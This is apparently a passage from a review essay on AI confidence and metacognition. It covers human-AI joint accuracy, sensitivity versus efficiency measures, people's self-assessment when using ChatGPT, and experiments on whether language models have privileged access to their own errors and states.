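joint accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + s)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

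with r = [logit(h) − logit(a)] / s − s/2, where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that the person overrules, and Φ(r + s) is the share of its wrong answers that the person overrules. The first part of the formula therefore counts the questions where the person keeps their own answer and is right. The second counts those where the person follows the AI and it is right.

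Here is what the formula gives for a person who is right 70% of the time and could work with either of two invented AIs:

| | More sensitive AI | More accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 75% | 80% |
| s | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Questions on which the person keeps their own answer | 31% | 11% |
| AI's accuracy on those questions | 43% | 64% |
| AI's accuracy on the other questions | 90% | 82% |
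| Joint accuracy | 83.6% | 80.6% |

The more sensitive AI makes more mistakes, but it reports low confidence on many of them. When its confidence is low, it is right 43% of the time, and the person can do much better. The more accurate AI rarely reports low confidence, and when it does, the person is only slightly more likely to be right than the AI.

Li and Steyvers call this an inversion. It requires a person who is accurate enough to take over from the AI. If the person is right only 25% of the time, they should nearly always follow the AI, so joint accuracy is 75.7% with the more sensitive AI and 80.0% with the more accurate one. With these two AIs, the more sensitive one gives higher joint accuracy only when the person is right more than about 57% of the time.

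If a person can tell from an AI's confidence exactly which of its answers are wrong, they replace only those, and joint accuracy is a + (1 − a)h. If the AI's confidence is useless, the person can only follow whichever of the two is more accurate overall. When the person is 70% accurate, an AI that is right half the time but whose errors can all be spotted from its confidence gives a joint accuracy of 85%, compared with 84% for an AI that is 84% accurate but has useless confidence.

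Errors that the person and the AI share reduce these gains. If the 70% accurate person and the 75% accurate AI make unrelated errors, both are wrong on 7.5% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 17.4%, so even someone who always chose the right answer when either had it would score only 82.6%, below the 83.6% in the table. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) focus on this problem in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* and derive a threshold of correlation above which they say no confidence-based rule can beat the better partner. The threshold is hard to rely on, though, because their approximate formula makes it rise with accuracy, while their explanation says that highly accurate partners need errors that are almost unrelated.

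More accurate models also tend to have confidence that better separates their right answers from their wrong ones, so users may not often have to choose between accuracy and better confidence. Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of older open models on a reading-comprehension test, taking confidence from token probabilities. Accuracy and type-2 AUROC, a measure of this separation, had a correlation of 0.84, although a few variants combined low accuracy with a high AUROC.

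### Tests of the framework

An analysis of existing data gives the framework moderate support. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers used a dataset in which 145 people each sorted 200 distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They paired people with 20 versions of five image classifiers. (They report 4,000 pairs, which would require 200 people rather than 145.) The people never saw the AI's answers. A statistical rule chose the answer from whichever partner was right more often at the level of confidence given.

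The framework's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the rule's actual accuracy. This is a weak test of the framework's account of sensitivity, because the partners' own accuracy strongly affects both predicted and actual joint accuracy. With the partners' accuracy held constant, sensitivity had a small, clear effect (β = 0.07 for the AI's and 0.06 for the person's). If these coefficients are in raw units, as they seem to be, raising the AI's AUROC by 0.1 added 0.7 percentage points to joint accuracy, and raising the person's by the same amount added 0.6. The framework predicted an effect about twice as large for the AI's sensitivity.

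The behavioural experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* tested whether people can use an AI's confidence themselves. The researchers recruited 110 people online and showed them three-second animations of falling dots in four colours. Participants chose the most common colour and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, and could revise their own. After each of the 100 trials, they learned the right answer.

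Each person worked with one of five AIs, whose accuracy and sensitivity the researchers had set in advance. The last column below shows the formula's result for each group's average unaided accuracy, and isn't from the paper.

| AI's accuracy | AI's type-2 AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
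| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Among the four equally accurate AIs, people did better with the more sensitive ones (β = 1.62, p < 0.001). Raising the AI's AUROC from 0.50 to 0.99 roughly doubled the odds that a person's final answer was right. It also added about 10 points to people's lead over whichever was more accurate alone, the person or the AI.

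People who used the least accurate AI had higher odds of a right final answer than people who used three of the more accurate AIs, each of which was 66% accurate. Relative to the group with the least accurate AI, the odds ratios for the other three groups were 0.49, 0.56 and 0.74, increasing as the AI's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.89. All three differences were statistically significant, although each group had only 21 to 23 people.

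This is good evidence that an inversion can happen with real people, but the more helpful AI had an AUROC of 0.99. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, the highest overall AUROC for stated confidence among 33 language models was 0.81. By the formula, a 55% accurate AI with an AUROC of 0.80 would raise a 57% accurate person's accuracy to 67%. That is barely better than the result with a 66% accurate AI whose confidence is useless, and worse than the 71% with a 66% accurate AI that has an AUROC of 0.76.

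People may also have other ways to recognise bad advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person's decision using how well they tell right advice from wrong and their general tendency to accept it. Their clues include the AI's confidence and their own knowledge of the question. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) similarly argues that a person's ability to overrule an AI at the right moments depends on more than how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

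### What if people misjudge themselves?

The framework assumes that people know how accurate they are, and they often don't. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time but believes they are right 80% of the time. They will overrule either of the two hypothetical AIs too often. Their joint accuracy falls from 81% to 79% with the more sensitive AI, and from 80% to 74% with the more accurate one. With the more accurate AI, they would do better to accept every answer. Overconfidence does less damage with the more sensitive AI because its most confident answers are still convincing enough for them to follow.

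In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) found overestimates of about this size. In their first study, 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT-4o at least once per problem as required. They scored 13.0 on average but thought they had scored 16.5. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who took the same test without AI averaged 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, so people using it did no better on average than it did by itself.

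In a statistical model of scores and estimates, these participants showed about twice as much upward bias as the earlier sample. By that comparison, AI help raised scores and made self-assessment worse, but the two samples came from different studies. The second study, with 452 people, had its own control group and promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
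| People | 245 | 207 |
| Score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Own estimate of the score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Here AI help raised scores by 3.6 points, but people overestimated their scores by about the same amount with or without it. The title of Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore stronger than the controlled comparison supports. However, higher scores leave less room to overestimate, which could hide some effect of the AI.

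Fernandes and colleagues also report that AI use removed the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which weaker performers overestimate themselves more because they are worse at judging their own skill. In their model, weaker performers' judgements were noisier than stronger performers' without AI, but not with it. However, the lowest scorers still overestimated themselves more than the highest scorers did in both groups. ChatGPT narrowed the range of scores, which left fewer weak performers to study.

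People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two studies. Their general knowledge of AI evidently didn't help them spot its mistakes on these problems.

The study measures calibration (through the overestimate) and sensitivity, but not metacognitive efficiency. The group with ChatGPT scored higher but had about the same AUROC, which might suggest lower efficiency, although many of their answers weren't really their own. In the first study, 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by copying in the question and accepting the reply. An efficiency score would compare their confidence with evidence that ChatGPT had and they may never have seen.

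*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also found no clear harm to self-assessment. Its 704 participants, in five groups with different kinds of AI help or none, predicted their scores on a six-question final test. The groups didn't differ significantly in prediction error or AUROC, and every group underestimated its score on average.

### Sensitivity for users, efficiency for developers

The formula for joint accuracy includes the AI's accuracy and sensitivity, but not its efficiency. Being able to tell which answers are wrong helps a user, whether or not the AI could have made them easier to spot with the evidence it had.

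The invented agents H and A from earlier illustrate the difference. H is 69% accurate with an M-ratio of 1, and A is 84% accurate with an M-ratio of 0.5. Both have a type-2 AUROC of 0.66. Paired with a 70% accurate person, H gives a joint accuracy of about 74% and A gives about 84%. Anyone who chose H for its perfect efficiency would lose 10 points. (These figures are approximate, because the agents' confidence doesn't exactly follow the two bell curves that the formula assumes.)

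Sensitivity also matters more to a user than calibration if the user can learn what the ratings mean and correct for poor calibration. The people in the dot experiment could learn how each AI's ratings related to its accuracy because they saw the right answer after every trial. Someone who asks a single medical question and takes "95% sure" at face value can't learn this, so calibration matters more there.

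Efficiency is more useful to someone who wants to improve the agent, because it helps show whether the agent's knowledge or its monitoring needs improving. H already uses all its evidence, so only better answers can make its confidence more informative. A's confidence could become more informative without A learning anything new. If A's M-ratio rose to 1, its AUROC would be 0.80 and its joint accuracy with the same person would rise from about 84% to 87%.

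*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* makes a similar distinction. It recommends better training data or a better architecture for a model that lacks knowledge, and recalibration for one that monitors itself badly. Recalibration is too simple a remedy, because it can't improve the AUROC if it keeps the confidence ratings in the same order. Li and Steyvers say that raising sensitivity typically requires changing the model's architecture or training.

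Where a task doesn't suit the M-ratio, developers can compare two models question by question. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* did this with four-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. It took the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence and checked how a newer model responded to them.

| Older and newer model | Type-2 AUROC | Confident errors checked | Share the newer model got right | Change in confidence on those still wrong |
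|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 to 0.77 | 321 | 83% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 0.71 to 0.80 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 points |

Both newer models have a higher AUROC, but for different reasons. Gemma 4 answered most of the troublesome questions correctly and remained almost as confident when it was still wrong. Its average confidence was 91% on 32 questions that it got wrong and its predecessor had got right. Opus 4.5 corrected fewer errors but became less confident in the answers it still got wrong.

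The way the questions were selected probably doesn't explain the Opus result. Choosing questions on which the older model was confident could by itself make the newer model look more cautious, since unusually high ratings tend to be less extreme on a second measurement. But in the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, confidence on the remaining errors barely changed (+0.2 points).

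## What does performance show about self-knowledge?

If an AI's confidence is informative, people can use it to catch the AI's mistakes without knowing why it is informative. They need to know why to judge whether the AI knows anything about itself. The argument from good performance to self-knowledge has three steps, and each rests on an assumption that may be false.

| Step | What it assumes | How it can fail |
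|---|---|---|
| From accurate answers to knowing which answers are right | The evidence behind the answers also reaches the confidence ratings | Noise or a squeezed scale loses some of the evidence |
| From informative confidence to monitoring oneself | The ratings depend on the agent's own state | The ratings follow how hard a question looks to anyone |
| From monitoring to self-knowledge in a fuller sense | The agent represents its state as a state of its own | The state changes the rating directly, and the agent never represents it |

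Accuracy and metacognitive efficiency can differ, so accurate answers don't show that a model can identify which of its answers are right. DeepSeek was the best of three models at distinguishing speech from writing, yet its ratings were the worst guide to its errors. This result doesn't show whether any of the models monitors itself. DeepSeek's ratings could come from real but noisy monitoring, and GPT-5's better ratings could come from something else, such as recognising which sentences are hard for everyone.

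### Signs of difficulty that anyone can see

An agent can score well on metacognitive measures without using any information about its own thinking. Suppose a stranger marks half of 200 two-choice questions as easy and half as hard, and the agent copies these marks as its confidence ratings. If it gets 95 of the easy questions and 55 of the hard ones right, its type-2 AUROC is 0.77, above the 0.71 of an ideal observer with the same accuracy on questions that are all equally hard. Its M-ratio, which corrects for accuracy, would also be high, at about 1.8. Scoring the easy and hard questions separately reveals the lack of self-knowledge, because the ratings within each group are identical and the AUROC is 0.5.

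People also rely on outward signs of this kind. Cash and colleagues describe three types of cue that the psychologist Asher Koriat distinguished:

- **Intrinsic cues** are features of the task, such as how hard a type of word is to memorise.
- **Extrinsic cues** are the circumstances. For example, people recall the last word on a list more easily than one in the middle.
- **Mnemonic cues** come from the person's own experience of answering, such as how easily a fact came to mind.

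An observer can see the word and its place on the list, but not how easily it came to the person's mind. So only mnemonic cues, such as ease of recall, require some access to one's own state.

Cash and Oppenheimer argue that chatbots almost certainly lack mnemonic cues, because these depend on feelings that artificial systems don't have. They think chatbots almost certainly have intrinsic cues, since training text contains plenty of information about which kinds of question are hard. They are less sure about extrinsic cues. An item's position on a list may not affect a chatbot's confidence, but an instruction to reconsider its answer might.

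If they are right, chatbots should have more trouble judging their answers to factual questions than their forecasts. People judge their knowledge of facts largely by how recall feels, but they can't recall the result of a future game. Cash and colleagues gave people and chatbots five tasks, and the results don't clearly show this pattern. Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged its trivia answers better than people judged theirs, but that is a poor test because people knew almost none of the answers.

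Having intrinsic cues doesn't guarantee using them well either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. They recognised the hardest tasks, but on the rest, their ratings barely tracked their own success.

The obvious reply to Cash and Oppenheimer is that a language model also has an internal signal. Its token probabilities come from its own processing of the question, and they predict correctness fairly well, as Cash, Oppenheimer and their colleagues acknowledge. Ease of recall is a useful cue for people because answers that come easily tend to be right, and a signal could be useful in the same way without being felt.

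This reply holds only if two further things are true. First, the model has to use the signal when it rates its confidence. This is doubtful, because token probabilities usually predict correctness much better than stated ratings do. Second, the signal has to contain something that an observer couldn't work out from the question. It may not, because a model may assign low probabilities mainly on questions that any model would find hard.

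### Can an agent predict its errors better than an observer can?

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can recognise in yourself without watching your own behaviour, but which other people have to infer from outward evidence. This suggests a test of confidence judgements. An agent that monitors itself should be better at predicting which of its answers are right than an equally capable observer with the same outside information.

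In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran this test on two large open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They trained each model to predict which MMLU questions it would get right and which the other would. When the predictor could read the answer it was judging, Qwen was more accurate about both models' answers, probably because it knew more of the facts. From the question alone, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

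The equal scores are only weak evidence that Llama has no special knowledge of itself. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so predicting success every time would do as well as either model. Llama may lack such knowledge, or the percentage of correct predictions may be too coarse a measure to detect it.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a more sensitive design in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the model's internal activity as it read the question. They trained other probes to predict the first model's success from a different model's activity on the same question. The experiment covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems.

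Across all the questions, a model's own activity did not consistently predict its success better than another model's activity did. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so signs that one would succeed usually applied to the other. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the model's own activity gave better predictions in all nine factual comparisons (three models on three sets of questions) but had no advantage in maths.

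The factual advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In a follow-up that added a larger model, the advantage for the original three models was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. The published percentages imply that the probes reading a model's own activity scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, where chance is 0.5. Using the best layer of each network instead of the average raised the advantage to 0.03 to 0.08.

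Restricting the test to disagreements also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If it has learned to rely on signs that the other model knows the answer, those signs will mislead it whenever the two models differ. The result is still good evidence that these models contain some information about their own factual knowledge that isn't available from a peer. But it is a poor measure of how much they contain, and it shows only that researchers can read this information from a model, not that the model can report it.

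Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, collected stated confidence from four recent models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on nine sets of tasks. To remove shared difficulty, they counted, for each model, how many of the other three had succeeded at each task, and compared the model's right and wrong answers only between tasks with the same count. Stated confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.74. The agent that copied a stranger's marks would score 0.5 if the count captured difficulty fully.

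The count can't do that, because three models give only four levels of difficulty. The tasks all three got right will include both trivial and fairly hard ones.

The models also rated their confidence after working through the problem. On three sets of longer tasks, such as fixing software faults, the researchers gave the transcript to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to judge whether the attempt had succeeded. Averaged over all the models and tasks, the fresh copy's AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the model that had done the work. Apparently, much of the useful evidence was in the transcript, where any capable reader could find it.

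*Confidence Comes from Experience* also describes a method that adjusts a model's confidence using a record of its past successes and failures on similar tasks. Using another model's record instead lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six sets of tasks. Each model therefore has its own pattern of failure. But anyone with the record can learn that pattern, so using it doesn't require privileged access.

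Comparing respondents on the same item would control for difficulty more thoroughly. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) describes such a comparison for models that locate objects in pictures. It uses 1,224 cases, across five models, in which one model is right and another is wrong about the same item. Each model's error-detection score is taken relative to its scores on other items, and the test is how often the model that erred has the higher relative score. If the score reflects only the difficulty the two models share, this happens half the time. The same method would work for a person and an AI who answer the same questions.

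### Predicting one's own behaviour

More experiments have tested whether a model can predict what it will do, which is easier to check than whether it will be right. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about their own responses, such as what the second character would be. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed too. The method failed on longer outputs, such as stories.

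In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage without special training. For example, they asked models to predict a particular word of their next response. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

A model could have this advantage simply because nothing else resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models. They measured which of two sentences each model gave a higher probability, then asked it which one was more grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of very different models, but no better than they matched those of very similar models, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point.

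*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results by proposing that a model predicts its own behaviour well because it uses the same learned concepts to predict the behaviour as to produce it. This would give the model an advantage over other models without requiring awareness of its own processing.

### A model can monitor itself and still miss its errors

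Privileged access to one's own state doesn't guarantee knowledge of one's own errors, because a false belief can be as firm as a true one. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, show how far the two can separate. They trained ten small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability that they would choose the right option. They then compared these predictions with the models' actual accuracy and with their consistency, defined as

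consistency = 1 − (entropy of the probabilities over the options) / log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 if a model is equally likely to choose any option and 1 if it always chooses the same one. Suppose a model gives one wrong option out of four a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

The models' predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training material, but followed consistency more closely on unfamiliar topics. After one model trained on medical questions, its predictions for medical topics it hadn't seen had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. The predictions were much too high on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. After training on arithmetic, the same model's predictions for new arithmetic problems had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy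 and 0.84 with consistency.

Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency "first-person" metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. They compare tracking accuracy to "third-person" knowledge, because the model has learned from examples which topics it does well on, as an observer could. Only the first-person signal transferred to new subjects.

A confident error can reflect some self-knowledge if the confidence tracks how consistently the model gives that answer. Most of GPT-4's mistakes on the four-choice questions about Japan were on questions it missed in about 85% of its runs. If it usually picked the same wrong option, 99% confidence was a bad estimate of its accuracy but a fairly good one of its consistency. The published averages can't confirm this, because they don't show which wrong options it chose.

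People may work in a similar way. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw was more closely related to how consistently they would give the same answer than to whether it was right. If so, even perfect self-monitoring could not reveal some of the errors that lower an agent's measured metacognitive sensitivity.

### When the report fails and the monitoring doesn't

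Low efficiency in stated confidence is also weak evidence that an agent doesn't monitor itself. The agent may have a good internal signal but express it badly, as the gap between token probabilities and stated ratings suggests.

The results of Yax and colleagues seem to support this. Before training, their models' stated estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. After training, a readout from the network had a correlation of 0.73. However, the training altered the network so much that it could no longer answer questions, and may have created a monitor that wasn't there before. The researchers also point out that the two correlations come from different kinds of measurement, a written number and a trained readout.

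Token probabilities don't establish that a model has self-knowledge either. They show that the model contains information about whether its answers are correct, but it may not use that information to monitor anything. An outside observer reads the probability and treats it as confidence.

A better approach is to give the agent a way to show its confidence besides ratings, as researchers who study animals have to do. Steyvers and Peters describe rats that waited longer for a food reward when they were more likely to have made the right choice, a pattern that matches the confidence ratings of people and monkeys. If a language model's decisions to bet on an answer or withhold it closely tracked whether the answer was correct, but its ratings didn't, the problem would be with the ratings.

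Kumaran's experiment, by contrast, suggests that the signal itself was more at fault than the models' report of it. Models could stand by an answer or abstain, and their ratings matched that choice more closely than they matched correctness.

Using one scale for several tasks can also help explain why ratings fail on one of them. GPT-4's ratings of its answers about Japan were informative in two of the three formats, so a general inability to use the scale can't explain its four-choice result. The same reasoning applies to the prefrontal patients, who rated their memory about as well as healthy people did. In both cases the problem must be specific to the task, though it could still be in the signal or in how the agent turned the signal into a rating.

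### Is useful confidence enough?

Researchers disagree about what should count as metacognition even when they agree about the data. Liu and colleagues found no consensus on what the term means in research on language models, where some authors use it for any process in which a model reviews and revises its output.

On the functional view, researchers should judge the process by what it achieves. Comsa and Shanahan have proposed a "lightweight" definition, by which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. Cash and colleagues likewise argue that metacognition doesn't require introspection, since people can judge their answers from cues they notice while doing a task.

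The best argument for this view is that it holds people and machines to the same standard. People often invent explanations for their own behaviour, and they may judge that they will remember something just because it feels familiar. If judgements based on indirect cues don't count as self-knowledge, neither does much of human metacognition. The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further and argues that people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others.

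Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the lightweight definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep, then shows you the thermometer when you wake. You can correctly report that you have a fever, and the fever caused your report, but you didn't learn about it by introspection. They propose that an AI introspects only if its process for learning about its internal states is more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

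They also tested Comsa and Shanahan's example, in which a model writes a sentence and then says whether its sampling temperature is high or low. Four models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentence, and neither kind of judgment was better than chance.

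This is still a test of results, because it measures only whether the agent does better than an observer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that genuine monitoring requires more. The agent must form a second-order representation, such as "I was guessing", that is about its first-order representation of the task. Steyvers and Peters report that psychologists typically think human confidence rests on a separate evaluation of this sort. Steyvers and Peters doubt that language models form one unless prompted to.

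Singh and colleagues support the requirement with a hypothetical program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of its internal activity passes a threshold. The program would detect tampering reliably, through a direct causal link and with access that no observer has, but it wouldn't represent its own state as anything. They also note that a model's internal activity is involved in everything it does. Nobody calls it introspection when a model labels a film review as positive, though the model is reading out an internal state then too.

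Experiments by Singh and colleagues show how easily a test can overstate self-knowledge. In an earlier study, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activity. The labels described how strongly a model held to a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B got 46% of the labels right in one condition. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", and none of the model's later processing, and it got 50% right.

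Singh and colleagues also revisited an experiment by Lindsey, in which Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had inserted a concept into their internal activity. They added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, but its internal activity was not altered. Four open models often reported tampering on these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish it from the effect of the prompt. The models seem to have detected something unusual without identifying what kind of thing it was.

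Correct reports alone can never satisfy the stronger view, as Singh and colleagues accept. Their practical test is whether researchers can separate the monitoring process from the process that does the task. A dissociation between accuracy and efficiency could help show this, but only if its cause is known. Brain damage that lowers efficiency but not accuracy is some evidence of a separate process in people. A low M-ratio in a language model is much weaker evidence, because random noise or the distribution of the evidence can lower the ratio even if the model has no monitor. A more telling experiment would disable a suspected monitor inside the model and check whether the model's confidence ratings get worse while its answers stay the same.

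Researchers had a similar dispute about animals. Smith, Hampton and others found that animals behaved as if they knew when they were uncertain, for example by declining difficult trials. Carruthers replied that first-order processes could explain such behaviour. An animal might avoid a certain kind of stimulus because its choices about that kind have rarely been rewarded, without representing its own uncertainty. According to Singh and colleagues, progress came when researchers such as Kepecs combined behavioural evidence with brain recordings. Researchers can already record and alter all of the internal activity of open language models, so equivalent experiments are easier to run than they were in animals.
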